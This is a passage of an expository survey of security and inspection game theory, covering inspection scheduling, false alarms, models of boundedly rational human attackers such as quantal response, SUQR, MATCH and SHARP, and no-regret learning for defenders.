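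The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, with the same factor b for every violation. A state that steals nuclear material in two steps might gain 1 from the first theft and 4 from the second, which completes a bomb. If the penalty is 1 for either theft, an inspector with one inspection left for the last two periods should use it in the first of them with probability 1/3 if the first theft has not happened, and 4/9 if it has succeeded. She doesn't know which situation she is in, so the simple recursion fails. Making a caught offender repay his earlier gains generally causes the same problem, because the penalty then grows with those gains.

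Von Stengel defends proportional penalties by arguing that the inspectee knows what is at stake even if the inspector doesn't. This is plausible for a fine that rises with the size of the offence, but less so for a treaty that imposes the same sanctions for any breach.

### Committing to the schedule

Commitment helps the inspector in the longer game, as it does in a single period. If she commits to her inspection probabilities, as Maschler proposed, she uses the same probabilities as before, and the inspectee obeys as long as she has inspections left.

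The three-period example shows the gain if the inspector again loses something, here 1/2, when a violation is caught, and the other numbers stay the same.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Violation succeeds | 70% | 50% |
| Inspector catches a violation | 20% | 0% |
| No violation | 10% | 50% |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Inspectee's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |

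The inspector still loses half of the time, because she uses her only inspection in period 1 or 2 and the attacker then violates. Commitment cannot prevent these losses, because they result from the fixed number of inspections.

As one direction for future work, von Stengel suggests replacing the quota with an overall frequency of inspections, which could help a great deal. With a penalty factor of 2, the best use of one inspection in three periods gives the inspector an expected payoff of −0.4. If she instead inspects each period independently with probability 1/3, she still averages one inspection per three periods, but the inspectee can no longer learn anything from her past inspections. His expected payoff from a violation is then 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 in every period, so a slightly higher inspection rate deters him throughout. However, she needs spare capacity, because about a quarter of the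 time she will have to make two or three inspections in the three periods.

### Inspections that miss violations

An inspection can miss a violation even when it takes place at the right time. If the inspection in the three-period example misses 20% of violations, an inspectee who violates during it loses 1 with probability 0.8 and gains 1 with probability 0.2, so the effective penalty falls from 1 to 0.6. The formulas still hold with a penalty of 0.6. The inspector inspects in period 1 with probability 1/3.6, or 28%, and the inspectee's expected gain is 0.56.

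Avenhaus and Krieger show that the form of the solution changes abruptly when inspections miss more than a certain share of violations, which is half in this example. Violating is then worthwhile even when an inspection is certain, so the inspectee no longer refrains from violating in the last period. He always violates at some point, choosing each period with equal probability, and the inspector also spreads her inspections evenly. At a miss rate of 60%, his expected payoff is 0.73.

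### How quickly must inspectors detect a violation?

In Dresher's game, the inspector must catch a violation in the period when it happens. The aim of nuclear safeguards is more complicated. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seeks the "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger derive two kinds of model from these phrases.

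One kind of inspection game sets a deadline after which detection is worth nothing. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components, and the times in its 2002 glossary range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. With a seven-day deadline for plutonium metal, a year becomes a game of 52 weekly periods, and monthly inspections would leave about three-quarters of them uncovered.

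In the other kind, every day counts. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, let the inspector's loss grow in proportion to the time between violation and detection. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a version in which a full inventory at the end of the year is sure to reveal any violation. The inspector adds k interim inspections, each of which misses a violation with probability β. The operator of the plant can start at the beginning of the year or right after any inspection. If he does violate, the expected time to detection under optimal play is

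length of the year / (1 + k × (1 − β))

With two inspections that each miss half of violations, the inspector should come three and six months into the year. An operator who starts violating in January is then detected after 3, 6 or 12 months with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an average of six months. The average is the same if he starts right after either inspection. He gains nothing from knowing the dates, so the inspector can announce them. With a seven-day deadline, announced inspections would be useless, because he could start right after one and finish long before the next.

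The formula also helps an agency choose between frequent and thorough inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 items, of which the operator has to falsify three, and a target of 2.9 months to detection. Three perfect inspections a year are not enough, but any of these plans would do:

| Inspections per year | Share of violations each may miss | Items checked per inspection | Items checked per year |
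|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 37% | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 48% | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 55% | 18 | 126 |

Five inspections are the cheapest of these options if the fixed cost of a visit is between 8 and 20 times the cost of checking one item. If the fixed cost is higher than that, four thorough inspections are cheaper.

### False alarms

False alarms waste both sides' time and money, even when the operator is honest. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, add them to the model with two inspections a year. They assume that a false alarm can occur only before a violation has started. An operator who delays a violation therefore risks false alarms in the meantime, which makes starting early more attractive, so the inspector should come earlier. The article followed a research project that had applied similar models, without false alarms, to two kinds of nuclear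 facility in one EU country.

Planners can safely ignore false alarms only where they are rare or cause the operator little loss. The article concludes that planners may ignore them because their effect on the inspection dates should be very small, but the effect is larger in its own numerical example. There, each inspection misses half of violations, and the operator's expected loss from false alarms at each inspection equals his gain from about five weeks of undetected activity. False alarms move the best inspection dates from three and six months to about two and four and a half. They also raise the penalty needed to deter violations. Without false alarms, the operator obeys if the penalty for detection is at least as large as his gain from six months of undetected activity. By the article's formula, false alarms raise this to seven and a half months, because an honest operator bears the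 loss from them at both inspections.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who announces her procedures in advance and whose inspections can raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee then acts legally. If he always does, every alarm is false, but the inspector must still follow up each one to deter violations.

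### When past conduct changes future scrutiny

Dresher's game ends when the inspector catches a violation. Von Stengel remarks that a known violator may face much tighter surveillance, but his model does not cover this. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington studied this later stage for environmental regulation. In his scheme, the regulator moves firms between a lenient group and a strict group according to their record. He showed that a firm may comply some of the time even if compliance costs more than the expected fine.

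Suppose a factory saves 1 in each period it pollutes, and the largest legal fine is 2. If the regulator inspects every factory 40% of the time, the expected fine is only 0.8, so they all pollute all the time. Now suppose she inspects the lenient group 20% of the time and moves offenders to the strict group without fining them. She inspects the strict group 40% of the time, fines offenders, and returns factories she finds in compliance to the lenient group.

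A factory that always pollutes ends up in the strict group and gains 0.2 per period on average. It does better by polluting in the lenient group, where it stays for five periods on average, and complying in the strict group, where it stays for two and a half. Its average gain is then 5/7.5, or 0.67, per period. The factory complies a third of the time, though the regulator inspects it in only 27% of periods. Most of the incentive comes from the prospect of returning to the lenient group, so the scheme works only if factories care enough about the future.

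The lenient group has to be worth returning to, which in this example means tolerating pollution there. A regulator may accept this for a pollutant that does harm gradually. The same approach would be a poor way to guard bomb material, where a single successful attack may be a disaster.

### When attacks remove targets

Attackers can also change what is left to defend. In *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott study a defender who protects a set of assets over several periods. In each period she announces her coverage probabilities and the attacker strikes one asset, which survives only if she has covered it. The surviving assets are the state of the game, and both players' choices determine how it changes.

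Their main example has three assets, two periods and one unit of coverage. The attacker gains 1 from destroying asset 1 and nothing from striking it when it is covered. He gains 4 from destroying asset 2 or 3, but loses 7 if the one he strikes is covered. A defender who ignores the future covers asset 1 with probability 38% and each of the others with probability 31%.

Over two periods, the defender should not cover asset 1, because covering it makes it a more attractive target. If the attacker destroys asset 1, he gains 1 now but can then strike only the two risky assets, for an expected −1.5 in the second period and a total of −0.5. If he strikes it while it is covered, he gains nothing now, but all three assets remain and he can expect 0.62 in the second period. The best policy covers assets 2 and 3 with probability 45% each and leaves a tenth of the coverage unused.

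The result depends on how much the players value the second period. If they give it less than about 47% of the weight of the first, the defender goes back to covering asset 1. The result also requires that the attacker strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues found that if he can choose not to strike, the defender again uses all her coverage and protects all three assets, with 35% on asset 1. They searched several thousand random games with this option and found none where covering an asset made that asset more attractive. Poachers and illegal fishers can easily stay at home, though an army already committed to battle may have to strike.

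## Attackers who are human and learn from past attempts

In most of the games described so far, the attacker always finds his best option. Real attackers have limited time and information, and many are poor at judging probabilities, so they sometimes choose a worse one. Researchers call this bounded rationality, whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's mistakes cannot hurt a defender who plays her best policy. In other games, they can greatly reduce her payoff even when they barely affect his. In the earlier four-target game, for example, the defender gets −0.50 only if the attacker breaks a four-way tie in her favour by choosing target 1. If he picks among the four at random, she gets −2.08 on average.

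### From best response to quantal response

A quantal response model gives every target some chance of attack and makes the attacker's better options more likely:

q(i) = e^(λ × U(i)) / Σⱼ e^(λ × U(j))

Here q(i) is the probability that he attacks target i, U(i) is his expected payoff there, and λ measures how accurately he chooses. If λ is 0, he is equally likely to attack any target. As λ grows, his behaviour approaches the best response. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best explains the choices people have made.

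With such an attacker, the defender can no longer break the tie by lowering the coverage of target 1 from 50% to 49%. If λ is 0.76, a value estimated from online players, this raises the chance that the attacker chooses target 1 only from 25% to 25.3%.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove that a quantal response attacker splits his attacks evenly between tied targets however large λ is, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium can overstate the defender's payoff. They simulated attacks on networks protected by decoys, in 144 scenarios where the defender was wrong about the attacker. Planning for quantal response improved her payoff by 46% to 175% compared with planning for a perfect attacker. Most of the gain came from handling ties better, rather than from spreading decoys more widely as the researchers had expected. Because the attackers were simulated, these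 results show how much a wrong assumption can reduce the defender's payoff, but not how people behave.

### Coverage, reward and penalty

Quantal response still assumes that attackers calculate expected payoffs, if imperfectly. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replace the expected payoff with a simple score:

score = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

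The subjective utility quantal response model, or SUQR, calculates attack probabilities with the same formula but replaces λ × U with the score. Adding the three terms is mathematically odd, because a reward counts just as much at a heavily guarded target as at an open one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb like this.

The weights, estimated from 33 people playing ten games, were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Penalties are negative numbers, so a harsher one makes a target less attractive. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters an attacker about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7.

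The predictions differ in the two-gate example. The rewards are 6 at gate A and 3 at gate B, there is no penalty, and the team is at B whenever it is not at A. If the team covers A 60% of the time, the SUQR scores are −3.69 for A and −2.83 for B, so the predicted chance of an attack on A is 30%.

| Coverage of gate A | Chance of attack at A, best response | Quantal response (λ = 0.76) | SUQR |
|---|---|---|---|
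| 50% | 100% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 100% | 61% | 30% |
| 70% | 0% | 44% | 6% |

A perfectly rational attacker switches from gate A to gate B as soon as coverage of A passes two-thirds. The others shift gradually, and the SUQR attacker starts to prefer B at much lower coverage of A because he puts so much weight on coverage.

If SUQR is right, the defender should cover A about 62.5% of the time, which lowers her expected loss from 2 to 1.95. Against a perfect attacker, her expected loss under the same policy is 2.25. Using a behavioural model is therefore hardly worth the risk in this game, but it can help far more when the two sides' payoffs differ.

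Nguyen and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 other sets of payoffs. The players' choices were statistically consistent with SUQR in 51% of them and with ordinary quantal response in 8%.

Attackers may also misjudge the coverage itself. *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) models people who have seen only a few patrols and lean towards assuming that all of the defender's options are equally likely. Someone who gives equal weight to that assumption and to the true policy would think that a team at gate A two-thirds of the time is there only 58% of the time, and gate A would then look like the better target.

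### Modelling mistakes or limiting their cost

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, present MATCH, a method that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without predicting human choices. It plans for an attacker who chooses perfectly. If he chooses something else, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times his own loss from the mistake. For example, if β is 1 and he gives up 2 by choosing badly, the defender can lose at most 2 more than planned.

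The usual policy for the four targets breaks this rule. An attacker who picks target 4 instead of target 1 loses nothing, but the defender's payoff falls from −0.50 to −4.67. With β set to 1, MATCH moves coverage from target 1 to the others.

| Target | Usual coverage | Defender expects | MATCH coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 26% | 0.48 | −0.74 |
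| 2 | 33% | −1.67 | 40% | −0.38 | −1.60 |
| 3 | 50% | −1.50 | 53% | −0.20 | −1.42 |
| 4 | 67% | −4.67 | 82% | −2.25 | −3.47 |

MATCH lowers the defender's payoff from −0.50 to −0.74 against a perfect attacker, but raises it from −2.08 to −1.27 against a quantal response attacker with λ = 0.76.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH and several alternatives with 253 people who played 5,956 games. Nguyen and colleagues report that MATCH beat planning for quantal response across more than 100 sets of payoffs, even when the researchers re-estimated λ from plenty of data and left β untuned. This result cast doubt on whether modelling human behaviour was worth the effort.

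Nguyen and colleagues then compared MATCH with planning for SUQR, in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. Most players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw each target's payoffs and coverage probability and chose one target to attack. The basic game had eight targets and three guards, modelled on the terminals at Los Angeles airport. The researchers also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit, and ran a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards. Each comparison used 22 sets of payoffs.

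| Players and game | SUQR significantly better | MATCH significantly better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 1 | 10 |

SUQR clearly performed best among the online workers. Its advantage was smaller when the weights came from different players or a smaller game, and grew again after the researchers re-estimated them for the 24-target game.

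The comparison is less one-sided when MATCH uses the same knowledge of human behaviour. A version of MATCH that used the SUQR score, with β tuned on SUQR's predictions, did significantly better than SUQR three times and significantly worse five times. Much of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from data on how people choose, which either method can use. The researchers also picked payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different policies, so the choice of method would probably matter less in a typical game.

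### How SHARP models experience

These experiments treat each attack as a separate decision, but poachers and smugglers come back and remember what happened last time. Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP to account for this. They tested it in an online game in which players act as poachers in a park with 25 cells, 96 animals and nine rangers. Players see the reward, penalty and coverage probability of each cell, then place a snare in one cell.

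The researchers first had to change how the model treats probabilities. When they fitted SUQR to the first round, coverage got a positive weight, as if the rangers attracted poachers. They prove that a defender who believed this would use a fixed plan, which leaves some cells permanently open. In reality, players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose among those with low to moderate coverage. SHARP therefore replaces each coverage probability p with

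f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ are estimated from the data. If δ is 2.2 and γ is 2.4, players treat 25% coverage as 14% and 75% coverage as 97%. Prospect theory, a leading psychological theory of risky choice, has the opposite pattern, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

SHARP's basic score for a cell is a weighted sum of this adjusted coverage, the number of animals, the penalty and the distance from the poacher's starting point. Treating animals and distance as separate terms, instead of combining them in one reward, roughly halved the prediction error.

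The model then adjusts the score for experience. It describes each cell by the same four features, which together form its profile. After each round, it calculates

vulnerability = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

for every profile that players attacked. A profile's attractiveness, A, is its average vulnerability over the rounds so far. If players had six successes and two failures with a profile in round 1, and two of each in round 2, the vulnerabilities are 0.5 and 0, so A is 0.25.

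When a profile has no results in a round, SHARP estimates its vulnerability from the five most similar profiles that do. Closer profiles get more weight, with one at distance 1 counting four times as much as one at distance 2. A success in one cell therefore also makes similar cells more attractive.

SHARP multiplies the animal and penalty terms by 1 + dA, and the coverage and distance terms by 1 − dA. The number d limits how much early results change the model's predictions. In a five-round experiment, d is 1/4 after the first round, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Kar and colleagues give the example of a cell with two animals, 25% coverage and a distance of 4. If A is 1 and d is 1/4, the cell's score rises from about −0.3 to just over 0.8, which roughly triples its odds of attack relative to a cell whose score stays the same. The defender then looks for the coverage that maximizes her expected payoff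 against these predicted attacks.

Some parts of the model are rather arbitrary. It uses d to reflect how wide a range of coverage players have faced, but d depends only on the number of rounds. A defender who showed the same map every week would trust the model more and more without learning how players respond to anything else. The penalty term is also doubtful. Kar, Fang and colleagues explain in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* that the penalty was the same in every cell, so the players' choices could not show how much they cared about it.

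### Five rounds with the same players

Kar and colleagues ran the game on Mechanical Turk in 20 settings, with a new group of players for each model they tested. Between 42 and 49 people played the first round of each setting, and an average of 38 completed all five rounds. A setting took 2.3 weeks on average, and players earned an average of $7.60, including $2.50 for finishing.

Every group began with a maximin policy, which maximizes the defender's worst-case expected payoff. After each round, the researchers fitted their model to the attacks so far, calculated a new policy and invited the same people back.

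Experience clearly affected players' choices. After a successful attack, 75% of players chose a similar profile in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. A perfect attacker would not have reacted to a failure, because the map already showed the true probabilities and the rangers' positions were randomly drawn again each round. But learning may not explain the whole gap, since someone who always prefers lightly guarded cells will succeed often and return to similar ones out of habit.

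The older models did badly in round 2, when they had data from only one round. On a map with most animals near the edges, the defender's payoffs were:

| Policy in round 2 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| SUQR with probability weighting | −5.26 |
| Maximin | −0.18 |
| SHARP | −0.10 |

Kar and colleagues attribute this more to the range of the data than to its quantity. Players saw only certain levels of coverage on the first map, so the models had to extrapolate how people would respond to others. On the map with most animals near the centre, SUQR's total payoff took all five rounds to overtake maximin's, and on the edge map it never did. The model originally used in PAWS, a patrol-planning tool for wildlife parks, did worst on both maps. These early losses would matter in a real park, where a round can last for months and rangers may lose faith in the software.

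SHARP did significantly better than the other models in every later round. Its lead over maximin in round 2 was tiny, so its main benefit at that stage was avoiding the others' heavy losses. A version that relied fully on early data still beat SUQR but did worse than the standard version, which suggests that adjusting for experience and relying less on early data both helped.

The team later repeated the experiment with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did best. These experts know far more about poaching than online workers do, but they work to stop poachers and may not choose as poachers would.

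### Stealing stars on a metro

Street thieves often plan less than poachers and change their minds when they see a police officer. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues studied this kind of crime with a treasure hunt on a metro network. Players travelled between six stations and collected stars wherever they found no officer. They knew how much time officers spent at each station on average, but could see an officer only when they were at the same station. Players who met an officer missed the stars at that station but faced no other penalty.

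Abbasi and colleagues compared ten models of the players' choices. Versions of SUQR predicted the choices much better than ordinary quantal response did, and adding probability weighting improved the predictions further. As in the poaching game, the weighting was the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

A follow-up analysis of 167 players found that those who had just collected stars were more likely to stay at the same station than those who had just met an officer. In the fitted model, meeting an officer cut the odds of staying by about 60%, while collecting stars raised them by about 16%. The pattern was consistent at stations with many stars but not at those with few.

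This is weaker evidence of bias than the poaching game provides. Leaving can be sensible for a player who has just met an officer, because the officer may still be at the station. The distinction matters to police because a thief who is avoiding a particular officer may return soon after the officer leaves, while one who has come to dislike the station may stay away longer.

Defenders can have the same habit. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers defend a small computer network against a learning program for 40 rounds. The workers were more likely to guard the same part of the network again after a success than after a failure, while automated defenders did not show this pattern. An attacker who noticed this could strike the part that a defender had just guarded unsuccessfully.

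### From paid players to terrorists and smugglers

Results from paid volunteers, or from a game about poaching, may be a poor guide to how terrorist groups and smuggling networks behave. People on Mechanical Turk risk a little money on a choice they may make in minutes, while a terrorist group can spend months planning a single attack and a smuggling network can pool what its couriers learn.

Abbasi and colleagues consider it justified to assume perfect rationality in counterterrorism, where an attacker has the time and motivation to plan carefully, but they consider the assumption weak for urban crime. Kar and colleagues designed SHARP for wildlife, fisheries and similar settings, where the number of animals or fish in an area gives a reasonable idea of what an attacker stands to gain.

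The best laboratory evidence against this objection comes from a test with Israeli intelligence experts. They chose more accurately than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were still far from perfect. Planning for a SUQR attacker gave the defender a higher payoff than planning for a perfect attacker in all 22 games, significantly so in 19. SUQR's weights also kept the same order of importance, with coverage first and penalty last. Still, the sample was only 27 people from one unit, and they were playing a game with no risk of prison or death.

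More recent work has studied skilled attackers on tasks closer to their real work. In the US-funded GAMBiT project, cybersecurity professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Some networks contained triggers meant to bring out biases. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) gives the example of planted passwords that tempt an attacker to persist with a risky shortcut. Another paper from the project, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), models a bias towards overreacting to the latest success or failure, which is close to the behaviour SHARP assumes.

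*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of these professionals. Their thinking style and appetite for risk predicted which techniques they used, but their expertise did not. More reflective attackers did less scanning and moved further through the network once inside. This suggests that skilled attackers differ in ways that a single λ cannot capture. However, the counts of techniques varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumes, so the p-values are probably too low. The triggers had no significant effect on the choice of technique, though a sample of 33 could easily miss a modest one. The analysis did not test whether attackers respond to coverage as SUQR predicts.

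Smugglers are probably more like the players in the repeated games than terrorists are, because they make many attempts and learn from their losses. Customs officers could estimate a model from seizures, but they would see mostly failed attempts, whereas Kar and colleagues saw every attack. Researchers can test predictions against real poachers in field trials with rangers, but terrorist attacks are too rare for a similar test.

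Without such data, a defender has more reason to limit the harm from an attacker's mistakes than to predict them in detail. In the four-target game, MATCH lowers her payoff by 0.24 if the attacker is perfect and raises it by 0.81 if he errs like an online player. If attacks are frequent, she can also use learning methods that need no model of how attackers think and that limit her regret, meaning her total shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight.

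## Defenders who learn from repeated attacks, and attackers who mislead them

To set up any of these games, the defender needs to know what the attacker gains from each target. At Los Angeles airport, experts supplied these values. A defender who faces frequent attacks can instead learn them by trying different policies and observing where the attacker strikes, though an attacker who notices this may have reason to mislead her.

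### Learning what the attacker wants

In the two-gate game, the defender loses 6 from an undetected attack at gate A and 3 from one at gate B. Suppose the attacker is an opportunist who values both gates equally, gaining 4 from an undetected attack at either and nothing if the team catches him. He attacks A if the team is there less than half the time, and B if it is there more than half. The defender doesn't know where he switches, but she can search for that point. If she always sets the team's share of time at A to the middle of the range that is still possible, ten attacks locate the point to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

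She can then put the team at A slightly more than half the time. The opportunist attacks B, and she loses about 1.5 on average. If she had assumed a zero-sum game and used the 2/3 policy, he would also have attacked B, but she would have lost 2.

The switching point divides the policies into two regions, each containing policies that lead to the same attack. If p is the share of time at A, the defender loses 6(1 − p) in one region and 3p in the other, so the best policy in each lies where the regions meet. With more targets, each target the attacker might choose has its own region. Each region is convex, meaning that if two policies both make the same target the attacker's best option, any mixture of them does too. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can calculate the boundaries and solve a linear program for each region, as described earlier, but one who doesn't can only play a policy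 and see which region it is in.

Letchford and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009. The number of attacks their method needs grows with the number of rosters. If each of 20 teams can guard one of its own two targets, there are more than a million rosters but only 40 coverage probabilities. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) therefore searches the coverage probabilities directly.

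Their main difficulty is finding small regions, because randomly chosen policies may never land in them. Blum and colleagues start with the targets the attacker has already chosen and look for the best policy that protects only those. If he responds by attacking a new target, the defender has found a new region and adds it to the search. If he never attacks an unprotected target, even as she increases protection of the others, she gains nothing by protecting it.

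Blum and colleagues prove that the number of attacks needed is at most proportional to n^6.5 for n targets, times a factor that depends on the required accuracy. For eight airport terminals, n^6.5 alone is about 740,000. This is a worst-case bound, and *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit to* has since offered new algorithms for the problem. But the defender needs an attacker who returns many times. Blum and colleagues concede that the approach is questionable for terrorists, but consider it reasonable for routine operations against smugglers.

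### When a test costs too much

Each policy the defender tests also exposes her to a real attack. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example in which one target is so valuable that she should not experiment.

Suppose a defender with one team loses 1,000 from an undetected attack on target 1 and 1 from an undetected attack on target 2. The attacker is equally likely to value both targets the same or to value target 1 twice as much. If the team spends 60% of its time guarding target 1 and the rest guarding target 2, the first type attacks target 2 and the second attacks target 1, so a single attack reveals the type. But the attacker has a 50% chance of being the second type, whose attack succeeds 40% of the time, so the defender's expected loss from this test is about 200.

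If the defender guards target 1 slightly more than two-thirds of the time, both types of attacker choose target 2, and she loses about 0.67 per attack. If she knew that the attacker valued both targets equally, she could reduce this loss to 0.5. Over ten attacks, the test would reduce her total loss by less than 1 on average.

Blum and colleagues describe a method by Marecki and colleagues that weighs these losses and benefits. It builds a tree of possible policies and responses, draws an attacker type at random from the defender's beliefs, and simulates the remaining rounds. The defender picks the policy with the best average total across many simulations. That total includes both what the defender loses by running a test and the value of what the test reveals.

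### Regret against a changing sequence of attackers

Many defenders face a series of attackers with different aims, so there is no single set of payoffs to learn. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the defender has a list of possible attacker types and knows each type's payoffs, but not which type will attack next. The attackers can arrive in any order, including the order that is worst for the defender.

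No method can guarantee a small loss in this setting, because the attackers may simply be hard to stop. Balcan and colleagues measure performance by regret:

regret = the defender's total loss − the total loss of the best fixed policy against the same attackers

The best fixed policy is the one she would have chosen if she had known in advance how often each type would come.

Suppose the two gates face both opportunists and saboteurs, and the saboteurs value gate A three times as much as gate B. A saboteur attacks A unless the team guards it more than 75% of the time. If 60 opportunists and 40 saboteurs arrive over 100 rounds, the best fixed policy is to guard A 75% of the time, with a total loss of 195. A defender who loses 215 has a regret of 20, or 0.2 per round.

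Whatever the mix of attackers, one of the policies 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% is best for the defender. The opportunists switch at 50% and the saboteurs at 75%, which divides the possible policies into three regions. Within each region, she knows how both types will respond, so her total loss changes linearly and is lowest at one end. With more targets, the candidates are the corners of the regions, or policies just beside them when an indifferent attacker would make the choice that is worse for her.

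The defender then draws one of these candidates at random in each round. Blum and colleagues explain a standard way to set the odds, called polynomial weights. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and its chance of selection is proportional to its weight. After each attack, the defender works out how much each candidate would have lost and updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − ε × loss)

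Losses are on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε controls how quickly the weights change. The table uses ε = 0.1, with losses divided by 6 for the update and ties broken in the defender's favour.

| Share of time at gate A | Loss to an opportunist | Loss to a saboteur | Chance of selection after 60 opportunists and 40 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.25 | 1.5 | 52% |
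| 100% | 3 | 3 | 8% |

After 100 rounds, the defender has nearly stopped using the two extreme policies. She still switches between the other two, but this adds little to her loss because their average losses are close, at 2.10 and 1.95.

Each attacker is assumed to see the policy drawn for his round, so drawing 0% or 100% with equal chance is much worse than using the 50% policy. An opportunist causes an average loss of 4.5 under the random draw, compared with 1.5 under the 50% policy. Attackers also need time to observe each policy, and Balcan and colleagues point to a version of their method that keeps each one for many rounds.

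### What square-root regret means

Balcan and colleagues prove that if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, her regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T. If the bound were exactly √T, her average regret per round would be at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

The full bound also grows with the number of targets n and the number of attacker types k:

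regret ≤ constant × √(T × n² × k × log(nk))

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of targets, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. The guarantee can still take a long time to become useful. With eight targets, four types and a constant of 1, the bound on average regret after 100 rounds is 2.98, which is uninformative because payoffs in the model lie between −1 and 1, so average regret can never exceed 2. The bound falls to 0.30 after 10,000 rounds, or about 27 years at one attack a day, although the method may do much better than its worst case.

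*Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a method whose regret bound does not depend on the number of targets. The method adds random noise to the record of past attackers, then uses the best policy for the altered record. With k attacker types, its average regret over T rounds is at most 2√(k/T). For four types and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. The method is fast if the defender can quickly calculate the best policy for a known mix of types, but that problem is hard in general. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) uses DOBSS, the program behind ARMOR, for this step.

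The defender also needs a complete list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if any type is possible, every method can have a regret of at least T/2, so the average regret per attack never falls. In their proof, each attacker does no harm if the defender's policy lies within a certain range. Each new range is half of the previous one, and the defender has to guess which half. She guesses wrong half of the time, but a single policy that lay within every range would have prevented all the harm.

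### When the defender sees only where attacks happen

A customs officer who finds a violation may not learn what type of attacker was behind it. A defender who sees only which target was attacked can still work out how common each type is by choosing policies to which the types respond differently. If the team is at gate A 60% of the time, opportunists attack B and saboteurs attack A, but if it is always at A, both types attack B and she learns nothing about the mix.

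Balcan and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks and set aside a few randomly chosen rounds in each block for tests. With k attacker types, k test policies are enough to estimate how every candidate policy would have performed. In each test, the defender only has to check whether one chosen target was attacked, which helps rangers who cannot watch a whole park at once. The tests use up some rounds, and the defender updates her weights only at the end of a block, so the regret bound grows with T^(2/3), faster than the square root of T.

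Later researchers reduced this growth rate. Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, let both sides use information such as traffic or weather, but their bound for a defender with limited feedback was slightly worse than T^(2/3). In 2025, Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues lowered the bound in that setting to √T × log T. The same year, Personnat and colleagues reached √(T log T) for several simultaneous attackers whose types come from a fixed probability distribution. In August 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor in their paper *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*.

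The table shows the average regret per round if every constant is 1.

| Growth of the bound | Year | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3) | 2015 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| √T × log T | 2025 | 0.46 | 0.092 |
| √(T log T) | 2025 | 0.21 | 0.030 |
| √T | 2026 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With equal constants, √T × log T falls below T^(2/3) only after about 24 million rounds. The bounds describe how quickly regret grows in the very long run, and the real constants and the games differ, so the table cannot show which method a port or park should use.

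### Changing numbers, types and intensities of attackers

In most of this work, one attacker strikes one target per round. Chen and colleagues let the number of attackers, their types and their intensities (how many targets each attacker strikes at once) change from round to round. Their examples are poachers who set more snares in some seasons and a computer intruder who takes over more machines over time.

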